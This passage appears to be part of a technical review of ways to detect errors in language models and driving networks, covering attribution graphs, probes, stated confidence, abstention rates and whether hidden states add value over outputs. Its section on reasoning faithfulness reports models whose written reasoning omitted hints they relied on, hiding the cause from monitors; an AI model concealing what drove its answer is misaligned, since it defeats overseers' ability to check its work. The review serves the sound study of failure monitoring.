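Boolean logic and arithmetic overlap somewhat, perhaps because both involve simplifying expressions with brackets. The classifier's failure to transfer between arithmetic and GSM8K is more surprising, since GSM8K's school math problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. The classifier may also have learned features of each task's text that happen to accompany errors in that task.

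Training on all three tasks together worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K, but the AUROC on Boolean logic fell by more than 0.10. An operator would therefore need labeled errors from each kind of task, and a single classifier might not work equally well on every task.

### Before and after the step

CRV normally builds its graph at the last token of a step, after the model has written any mistake in that step. If the step is "7 * 14 = 98", the graph traces how the model produced the token after 98, not how it came to multiply 7 by 14. Some evidence of the error may remain, because the model's hidden states still depend on the whole step.

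Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the new step. These graphs forecast errors in the new step with an AUROC of 0.687 on Boolean logic, 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the forecast was as good as the later check.

That makes it less likely that the GSM8K score comes from observing a faulty calculation. The earlier graph precedes the calculation, but it can still reflect a difficult problem or a long solution. On arithmetic, using the graph from the end of the step raised the AUROC by 0.065, so the later graph probably does contain some information about the error itself.

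In principle, either version could flag a mistake before the model builds on it, but the computation required makes this impractical. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama's transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 high-end GPUs, and another model would need its own set. CRV then builds a new graph for every step. They estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than probes or confidence scores.

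### Follow-up studies

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programs written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph per line of code. GPT-4o labeled the lines as correct or wrong. The classifier's AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, while the best baselines ranged from 0.51 to 0.59. Catching 95% of the wrong lines meant also flagging about 80% of the correct ones, much as on GSM8K. A classifier trained on one programming language and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.62.

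These results extend CRV to a second model and a new kind of task, but they aren't an independent replication because the two studies share a lead author. *CodeCircuit* doesn't compare the graphs with a trained probe, and probes have done well on code in other studies.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used five statistics about graph structure to predict when models that process both images and text would hallucinate. The AUROC was 0.68, which the paper calls modest. The only baselines were random guessing and always predicting a hallucination.

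Graphs built with transcoders are also hard to use on realistic tasks, because they usually work only for short prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces a kind of attribution graph that needs less computation and no transcoders, and applies it to failures from standard benchmarks, including agent tasks that averaged over 12,000 tokens. Each graph explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one, so somebody must already know both tokens. The researchers found a suitable pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and the graphs were informative for only some of these. The method could help a developer investigate a failure that has already been identified, but it can't detect new ones.

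### Switching off a multiplication feature

Zhao and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from changing the model's computation. They asked Llama to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7), which equals 147. Llama correctly computed 5+9=14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7 and answered 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's statistics pointed to an unusually active feature late in the network. The researchers identified it as feature 91814, a last-layer feature they associated with multiplication. They ran the solution again up to the mistake and held this feature at zero. This time, Llama wrote 14+7=21 and then 7*21=147.

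In a second example, Llama had to evaluate −(5+(4*9)), which equals −41. Instead of negating 41, it subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, Llama multiplied −1 by 41 and got the right answer. He and colleagues report a similar fix in code, where switching off one feature corrected a line that could have made a search program loop forever.

These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than any AUROC, because in each case changing the feature clearly affected what the model wrote next. But the mistake may have started earlier in the network. After the last layer, the network does little more than turn the hidden state into token probabilities. Earlier layers may already have selected multiplication, and feature 91814 may only have passed that selection on to the output. Switching it off would then have blocked multiplication and left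 addition, the only other operation in the expression.

Llama also didn't need much help to get this problem right. It solves 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operations, so many other disturbances might also have corrected its answer. The corrected solution also includes a multiplication, 7*21. If the feature was still switched off at that point, Llama could multiply without it. If the researchers had already switched it back on, they relied on knowing exactly where the mistake was.

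A feature's name may also be wrong. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in earlier work on tracing these graphs, people decided what each feature meant by inspecting examples, without a consistent procedure. A feature that seems to represent multiplication may respond to something narrower, such as an asterisk in a particular position.

Zhao and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory, and they don't report how often such repairs fail. In a stronger test, the researchers would set the rule for choosing a feature in advance and apply it to every flagged step, including the false alarms. They could then count how many wrong steps this corrected and how many correct steps it made wrong. Switching off random, equally active features would show how often an arbitrary disturbance helps.

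It is also unclear how fully the graphs describe Llama. The original model wrote the solutions, but the graphs come from a copy with transcoders in place of its MLPs. He and colleagues describe a correction that adds "error nodes" to supply whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The copy's output then matches the original's, but the computation inside the error nodes remains unexplained. The method also treats attention as fixed, so a graph can show that information from one token influenced the answer, but not why the model attended to that token over another.

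### When the right value doesn't reach the answer

Some errors seem to occur because the model fails to use information it already has. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call these procedural hallucinations. In one of their tests, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of these prompts correctly. Most of its errors were other words from the list of about 50 possible answers.

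For these errors, a probe on the last layer's hidden state identified the correct word 74% of the time. Karim and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 2%, or one word in 50, which is too low a baseline because only two words had been assigned to keys. A probe that recognized both words but couldn't tell which belonged to KEY1 would be right half the time. Since 74% is well above that, the hidden state probably contained the right answer in many of these cases.

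The other results are weaker. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder test, the prompt gave one key three values in turn, and the model had to recall the first. With the shorter filler, the probe was right 35% of the time, about what it would get by choosing among the three values at random. With the longer filler, its accuracy was 12%. These results give little evidence that the model still had the right answer in a usable form.

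To find where the models lost the right answer, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in whether the filler was misleading. They copied one component's output from the run with harmless filler into the run with misleading filler. Attention in the late layers tended to restore the right answer, while the late MLPs tended to push the model toward the wrong one. The most helpful attention layer restored between 18% and 36% of the right answer's lost advantage, depending on the model. These averages cover about 160 prompt pairs per model, so they are much stronger evidence about causes than a few selected repairs.

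Restating the correct key and value in the prompt every 128 tokens helped far more. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This requires knowing which facts to repeat, and it didn't work for every model. On the harder test with 2,048 tokens of filler, a small Llama model's accuracy stayed close to zero because the model had stopped giving any of the possible answers.

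A monitor could catch such errors by raising an alarm whenever a probe's reading differs from the model's answer, as the arithmetic monitor of Sun and colleagues does. Karim and colleagues didn't test such a monitor. They report the probe's accuracy only on the model's errors, so it isn't known how often the probe would contradict a correct answer. Their prompts were also artificial, although *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar case for GSM8K, using the same Llama model as CRV.

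## What a model says about its own reliability

Users can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right. This works on models whose hidden states outsiders can't record, such as Claude and Gemini, and takes only a few extra tokens. But the model generates this judgment the same way it generates the answer, so the judgment can be wrong too.

### Stated confidence

The simplest procedure is to ask for a percentage along with the answer and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. A model is well calibrated if the percentages match its results, so that 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and only ever states one of two figures:

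| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\rvert = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

An operator could correct this by reading every "90%" as 75% and every "60%" as 55%. The calibration error on these answers would then be zero, but the monitor would be no better at finding mistakes. Its AUROC would stay at 0.61 because the answers keep the same order. A model that gave 65% as its confidence in every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, since 130 of the 200 answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

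Calibration matters when somebody has to act on the number. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and silence earns nothing, then answering pays on average only when the chance p of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, a model should abstain when its confidence is below 80%. But models don't seem to use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain, even when the penalties make abstaining the best choice. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophy paper about agents that correct their own work, cites this finding from a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. An operator who wants answers withheld below 80% confidence would therefore do better to enforce the rule in separate software than to leave it to the model.

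Stated confidence has also done worse than hidden states where researchers compared the two, as Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues did for programs.

### The probability of "true"

A monitor can prompt the model for a yes-or-no verdict on whether its answer is correct, instead of a percentage. At the rates that Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, 1,000 answers would include about 245 wrong ones, and a "no" would flag 78 of these along with 15 correct answers. About 84% of the alarms would be right, but the monitor would miss about two-thirds of the errors. An operator couldn't catch more by lowering the threshold, because the verdict has only two values.

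Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, get a graded score from the same kind of question:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows it the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The monitor reads the probability that the model gives to "true" as its next token, without waiting for it to write anything.

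If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.72 and "false" 0.18, with the rest on other tokens, the monitor can divide 0.72 by their sum, 0.90, to get a score of 0.80. This requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their own sampled answers to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues compared this method with probes on the same questions. Agolli reports that, for one model and one set of questions, the probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.74 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.85. The probe had the advantage of training on labeled answers, which the model did not have, so the labels may explain part of the 0.11 gap.

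Agolli instead concludes from it that a model may hold information about its errors that its self-assessment can't use. If so, software that deletes every conclusion the model doubts could make the model worse. In Agolli's example, an outside critic has questioned 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 don't. The agent keeps a conclusion when some internal signal is present, as it is for 95 of the sound ones and 45 of the others. Its self-assessment can't use that signal and relies on a separate clue.

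In this example, the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound. A self-assessment can be very accurate overall but wrong more than half the time when it would overrule the agent. Agolli suggests using a negative verdict to trigger a further check instead of a deletion. The numbers are invented, and Agolli doesn't show that any current system works this way, but a developer could count the same cases in a real one.

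### Explanations that agree

A monitor can also ask the model to explain its answer several times, in separate conversations, and check whether the explanations agree. This extends semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of short answers, to the reasons the model gives for them.

Suppose a model answers in five separate conversations that tin melts at a lower temperature than lead. The semantic entropy of the five answers is 0, but the explanations put tin's melting point at 232°C three times, at 180°C once and at 310°C once. The answer is right, but the supporting facts are inconsistent, so a user who needs the temperature should check it. The monitor has to count only contradictions, because two different explanations can both be correct, as two different proofs of the same theorem can both be valid.

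The method fails if the model repeats the same false reason every time. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are, which Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried to measure. They put trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question up to 30 times without adding hints, varied the instructions and the randomness of the sampling, and sorted the wrong answers into three types:

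- Recoverable errors, where at least one version of the question got the right answer.
- Persistent errors, where no version got the right answer and the model never expressed doubt.
- Admitted uncertainty, where no version got the right answer but the model expressed doubt at least once.

They sorted the errors twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, and then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table also shows the average miss rate of seven detectors that use some measure of uncertainty:

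| | Persistent | Recoverable | Admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share of errors, doubt invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The invitation moved most of the persistent errors into the last column, so adding one sentence to a prompt can lead the model to express doubt that it otherwise leaves out. But the table exaggerates the effect, because a single expression of doubt across all the versions of a question was enough to count, and a user normally asks only once.

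The errors that persisted are the most dangerous kind, because the model asserted something false even when invited to admit ignorance. The detectors missed half of these errors, and they varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any single detector. The miss rate also doesn't measure how many correct answers a detector wrongly flags.

Kim and colleagues then grouped the detectors by the kind of uncertainty they use. Detectors based on uncertainty expressed in the model's wording were the best at flagging admitted uncertainty and the worst at flagging persistent errors. Detectors based on internal signals did better on persistent errors than on recoverable ones. Detectors that compare sampled responses were the most useful for correcting recoverable errors, which makes sense because the model sometimes answers these questions correctly.

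The groups were small. Only two detectors used verbal signals, and one of those also belonged to the internal group. But the pattern fits the results of Tan and colleagues, whose probes caught some of the errors that a model repeats in every sample.

### Does the reasoning reflect the computation?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of problems. How useful this check is depends partly on faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

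A model's explanation can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that it describes a valid method other than the one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

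Researchers can't trace every answer like this, so Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs only text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they proceeded as follows:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. There were six kinds of hint.
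3. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Since only the hint had changed, it had very probably caused the switch. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

When the models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rest of the time, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

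If the hint is wrong, someone monitoring for failures would see a plausible argument for C and no sign of the hint that led the model to it. Finding the cause would take a different test, such as removing the hint and asking again.

The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks that require intermediate steps. A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing anything down, but in a long calculation it reads the intermediate results it has written and builds on them. The text is then part of the computation, so a wrong number in it is likely to affect the answer.

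Readers can find mistakes in a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is unfaithful. The claim that 7 times 14 is 96 is false whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. The grading model in the tests by Cheung and colleagues detected wrong arithmetic steps from the text alone, without evidence that the steps were faithful. Such mistakes are useful evidence, but their absence is weaker evidence, because a model that settled on an answer for some other reason may still write a tidy argument for it.

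### Planting a concept in the hidden states

The hint experiment compares a model's reasoning with its behavior. A researcher can also test whether a model can report on its own hidden states by changing those states and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

To plant the concept of capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its hidden state on a control prompt. Adding the difference v to the hidden state h during a new conversation plants the concept:

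$$v = h_{\text{capitals}} - h_{\text{control}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that somebody might inject "thoughts" into its hidden states and asked whether it noticed any. In control trials, he injected nothing. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

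Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and only when Lindsey planted it at a suitable layer and strength. The other models that succeeded did so less often. Because Lindsey controlled the cause, these results are enough to show that a report can depend on a hidden state. But 20% would be poor recall for a monitor, and a planted concept is probably easier to notice than a date the model has learned wrongly. Lindsey also warns that models add unverifiable details about the experience, which they may have made up.

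Another experiment comes closer to testing error detection. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's response and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently refers back to its earlier hidden states to judge whether a word was intentional.

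A check like this could catch slips, for example when random sampling picks a word to which the model gave a low probability. It would probably miss an error that comes from a false belief, since the earlier hidden states would already point to the wrong answer. Comparing samples has the same weakness.

These abilities don't seem to come from one general faculty. In Opus 4 and 4.1, recognizing an inserted word depended most on an earlier layer than two of the other abilities did. Training also matters, since some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Lindsey describes as trained to avoid refusals did better. A model that reports nothing unusual may therefore have failed to notice, or its training may have discouraged it from answering such questions.

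### How often models admit ignorance

A model can also warn of failure by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, as defined on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

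$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models did no better. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

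The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Together with the other figures, this makes it possible to work out roughly what happened to all the questions:

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
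| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, but it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It scores well because there are relatively few such questions. When it does answer, it is wrong about one time in eight, compared with one in five for Opus 5.5 and one in 25 for Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, so its wrong answers should make up between about 12% and 20% of all questions.

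If an operator treats every response that isn't a definite answer as an alarm, recall is 100% minus the hallucination rate. This alarm would catch 96% of Argon's failures and 41% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The false alarm rate is unknown, because nobody can tell how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. Carbon got 10 percentage points more of the questions right than Argon and only about 3 points more wrong. This suggests that caution may reduce the number of correct answers, though Carbon may simply have learned more.

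A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also varies with reasoning effort. Carbon's falls from 11% to 4% at medium effort, so an operator can't assume that more reasoning makes a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing partly on how developers test models. Most tests give credit for right answers and take nothing off for wrong ones, so a model trained to do well on them should attempt every question. The firm's net score does penalize wrong answers, but only as much as it rewards right ones (c = 1 in the rule for penalties), so a guess still raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. In medicine or law, where one wrong answer can do more harm than several right ones do good,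 a model would need to decline more often than this score rewards.

The questions are also harder than most of what people ask. For the 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish one model from another. In everyday use, a model would face fewer questions it can't answer, but the test doesn't measure whether it would be better or worse at recognizing them.

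## Whether internal access adds to what outputs already show

To read a model's hidden states, an operator needs access to its weights and usually a set of labeled failures for each new model. The effort is worthwhile only if it reveals failures that a good monitor without this access would miss. Many of the studies described so far can't show this, because they compared an internal signal with just one or two simple alternatives. The original ThirdEye study, for instance, compared its method only with SelfOracle.

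### Testing for added value

A fair test needs two monitors. Researchers build the best one they can from the model's inputs and outputs, build another from the same information plus the hidden states, and run both on the same cases. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, call the difference the conditional gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

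Here S is everything the monitor can use without internals, and H is the hidden states.

Comparing the hidden states alone with the outputs alone is easier, but the result can mislead. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which a classifier labels the part of speech of each word in a sentence. A baseline that uses only the word itself gets 75% right. It fails on words such as "record", which can be either a noun or a verb. Hewitt then imagines a representation that contains information only about the words the baseline gets wrong. On its own, it scores 25%, 50 points below the baseline. Together, they get every word right, 25 points more than the baseline alone.

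The same could be true of a failure monitor. A probe that detected only confident errors would look poor on its own but still be very useful alongside a confidence score.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this idea into a general method. For a baseline B and a hidden state φ, they compute

$$\text{Perf}([B;\varphi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where Perf is the performance of a classifier trained on the inputs in brackets. The zeros take the place of the hidden state, so that both classifiers have the same number of inputs.

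It is unclear what a gain from internal access could consist of, because a model computes its hidden states from the text by fixed rules. In principle, somebody could use the text to work out anything the hidden states reveal, by running a copy of the model if necessary. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, ignores the work this takes. By that measure, an encrypted document reveals as much about its topic as the readable version.

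Hewitt and colleagues therefore count only the information that a chosen family of classifiers 𝒱, such as logistic regressions, can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\varphi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B,\varphi)$$

Y is the outcome to predict, here whether the model fails. Each H term is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can achieve with those inputs. This is the same loss that researchers minimize when they fit a probe, without the penalty on large weights. A gain therefore means that the hidden states make some information easier to extract. The text may still contain that information, and a better reader of the text could make the gain disappear.

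### An audit of two driving networks

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test on VAD, a network that uses camera images to plan a car's path for the next three seconds. They compared each planned path with the one a human driver took in recorded drives. In their main test, a plan counted as a failure if it was more than 2 meters from the driver's path on average.

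Their probe read 512 numbers from the part of VAD that plans the path. The monitor without internals had only 24 numbers: nine for the car's own state, three for the driving command (such as an instruction to turn left), and twelve for the coordinates of the planned path. Both were small neural networks of the same kind. A third monitor used all 536 numbers. The table gives the AUROC for this and four other definitions of failure:

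| The plan fails if it | Internals | State, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| is over 2 m from the driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| ends over 1 m to the side of the driver's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| ends with a heading over 10° off the driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | |
| touches the road's boundary when the driver didn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

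The planned path and the car's state predicted failure better than the probe did, although the probe's score of 0.868 would look like a clear success without that comparison. Adding the model's internal signals to the path and state didn't help. The only increase, from 0.922 to 0.925, is too small to distinguish from chance.

Advani and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had compared the probe only with weaker baselines. For a slightly broader definition of failure, which also counted collisions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.844. It beat a monitor that used the car's state and command (0.753) and another that used the planned path and command (0.815), but not one that used all three (0.900).

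The difference also matters when an operator uses these methods to reject plans. By the broader definition, 31.4% of the plans failed. If the operator rejected the fifth of plans that the probe rated riskiest, 20.0% of the remaining plans would fail. The failure rate would be 17.1% with the monitor that used no internals and 17.6% with everything combined.

The outside monitor may have an advantage in this comparison, since it receives the planned path and most of these failures depend on how far that path is from the driver's. The last two definitions depend instead on where other road users are and where the road ends, and the outside monitor receives neither. It still did about as well as the probe on near misses and better on the road boundary. The near-miss results only compare separate monitors, though, with no score for the two combined. As in Hewitt's grammar example, two signals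 that tie may still work better together.

Extra inputs can lower a classifier's score when training data is limited, because the classifier fits coincidences in the data, and 512 more inputs provide more of them. With unlimited data, it would learn to ignore useless inputs. The audit therefore shows that these classifiers couldn't use the internals, but the internals may still contain useful information. Advani and colleagues also trained a separate model to correct the outside monitor's errors using the internals. This model gave the internals some weight, but the improvement was again too small to distinguish from chance.

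They found much the same with LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. A map failed if its lanes were on average more than half a meter from the true ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.780. A monitor based on 167 features of the drawn lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence, scored 0.825, and the two together scored 0.811 (95% confidence interval for the change from the output monitor alone, −0.035 to +0.008). Combining the two monitors' final scores instead raised the AUROC by 0.007 (interval −0.002 to +0.015). These results leave room for a small benefit, but it would hardly matter in practice. After rejecting the riskiest fifth of the maps, 32.9% of the rest failed without internals and 32.8% with them.

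The audit covers only two networks and fairly simple probes. The VAD tests use recordings, so the car never carries out the plan. A plan that touches the boundary might have been corrected a moment later. For LaneSegNet, the definition of failure covers only lanes that match a real one, so a map that leaves out a lane can still count as a success.

### Recognizing a turn

VAD rarely gets the heading wrong on a straight road and often does in a turn, so a monitor can score well on heading errors just by recognizing turns. The heading AUROCs in the table, all above 0.9, therefore make the monitors look much better than they are.

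Suppose a planner handles 1,000 frames:

| | Frames | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 800 | 40 (5%) | 760 |
| Turning | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 |

A monitor gives every turning frame a score of 1 and every straight frame a score of 0. To find its AUROC, pair each of the 120 failures with each of the 880 successes, which makes 105,600 pairs. In 80 × 760 = 60,800 of them, the failure is in a turn and the success on a straight road, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In another 40,000, both frames are of the same type, so they tie and count half. The monitor gets only the remaining 4,800 wrong:

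$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{60{,}800 + 0.5 \times 40{,}000}{105{,}600} \approx 0.765$$

Within the turns, however, every frame has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the monitor can't predict which turn will go wrong. The AUROC is also 0.5 on straight roads, for the same reason.

Something close to this happened with VAD. The driving command alone predicted heading failures with an AUROC of 0.795, but on strongly curved paths, where most of these failures occur, all the monitors were near chance. The monitors for sideways error did better on those paths, with a best AUROC of about 0.70. Sideways failures occurred in 25% of plans on nearly straight paths and 53% on strongly curved ones.

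A test for added value can mislead in the same way. If the baseline had lacked the driving command and the planned path, a probe that only recognized turns would have appeared to add a lot. Researchers can guard against this by including such facts in the baseline and scoring each type of situation separately as well.

### How strong the baseline is

A baseline without internal access can use more information with language models than with driving networks, including the wording of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement between samples. Li and colleagues combined all of these for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of a software weakness or an attack technique and gave its catalog number. An answer counted as an error if it included a number that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

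| | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 17% |

Hidden states alone did best on recall, but they added least to the baseline there, 0.002 and 0.004, compared with 0.028 and 0.039 on multiple choice. The recall baseline was already so close to 1 that little improvement was possible. As a share of the possible improvement, shown in the last column, the hidden states helped about equally on both tasks.

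The recall baseline did so well partly because the same invented catalog numbers appeared in both training and test answers, which meant a classifier could learn which numbers were fake. For Qwen, the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. This method would presumably not work for a number the classifier had not seen in training.

Weaker baselines made the hidden states look more valuable. Llama tends to explain its multiple-choice answers. When the baseline left out this explanation and included only the text of the chosen option, the gain from hidden states was 0.060 instead of 0.039. The gain also depended on the classifier. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's gain on multiple choice from 0.029 to 0.005, which could be chance.

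*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small advantage. Its probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than features of the prompt at predicting whether answers were correct, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. Differences of that size could be noise. The paper suggests an explanation: a model's hidden states must reflect its own decision to refuse a question, but the model may have no representation of whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

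### A paper that reversed its conclusion

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, originally argued that hidden states contain much more information about the right answer than a model's output does. Their method is simple. For each of N = 50 questions with known answers, they record the hidden state h after the correct answer A and after each wrong answer w, scale each state to length 1, and average the differences:

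$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(Q_i,A_i) - \text{mean}_w\, h(Q_i,w)\Big)$$

For a new question, the method multiplies each candidate answer's hidden state by this direction and chooses the candidate with the highest result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 66.5% right this way, compared with 44.4% for the baseline. On TruthfulQA, the method beat the baseline by 38 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model.

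The baseline was weak, however. It chose the candidate answer to which the model assigned the highest probability after the question. That score depends on length and phrasing, and the model scores each candidate without seeing the others. A stronger baseline lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each letter.

The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* in its public record. The new version covers 12 models instead of five and compares the direction with lettered outputs. The direction generally did worse than the best of these outputs, except on TruthfulQA, so the negative conclusion stands. The record is still labelled as the first version, dated 6 October 2026, so it doesn't show when the text changed.

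The exception is plausible because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. A model may give a common falsehood a high probability even when its hidden states contain some sign of the truth. But Li and colleagues point out that classifiers can also pick up cues in a dataset that are unrelated to truth, so a result from one unusual set of questions is weak evidence.

### Confident errors in financial answers

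The best case for internal access comes from a model's confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings, such as the percentage change in a firm's revenue. Each model answered every question once, and the answer counted as confident if eight further samples all gave the same result. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

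The baseline combined three scores based on token probabilities with the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. Wang trained it on the same labeled answers as the probe and, to be generous, reported the best of three types of classifier. These are the AUROCs among confident answers:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined output scores | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
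| Probe before the answer | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the whole answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

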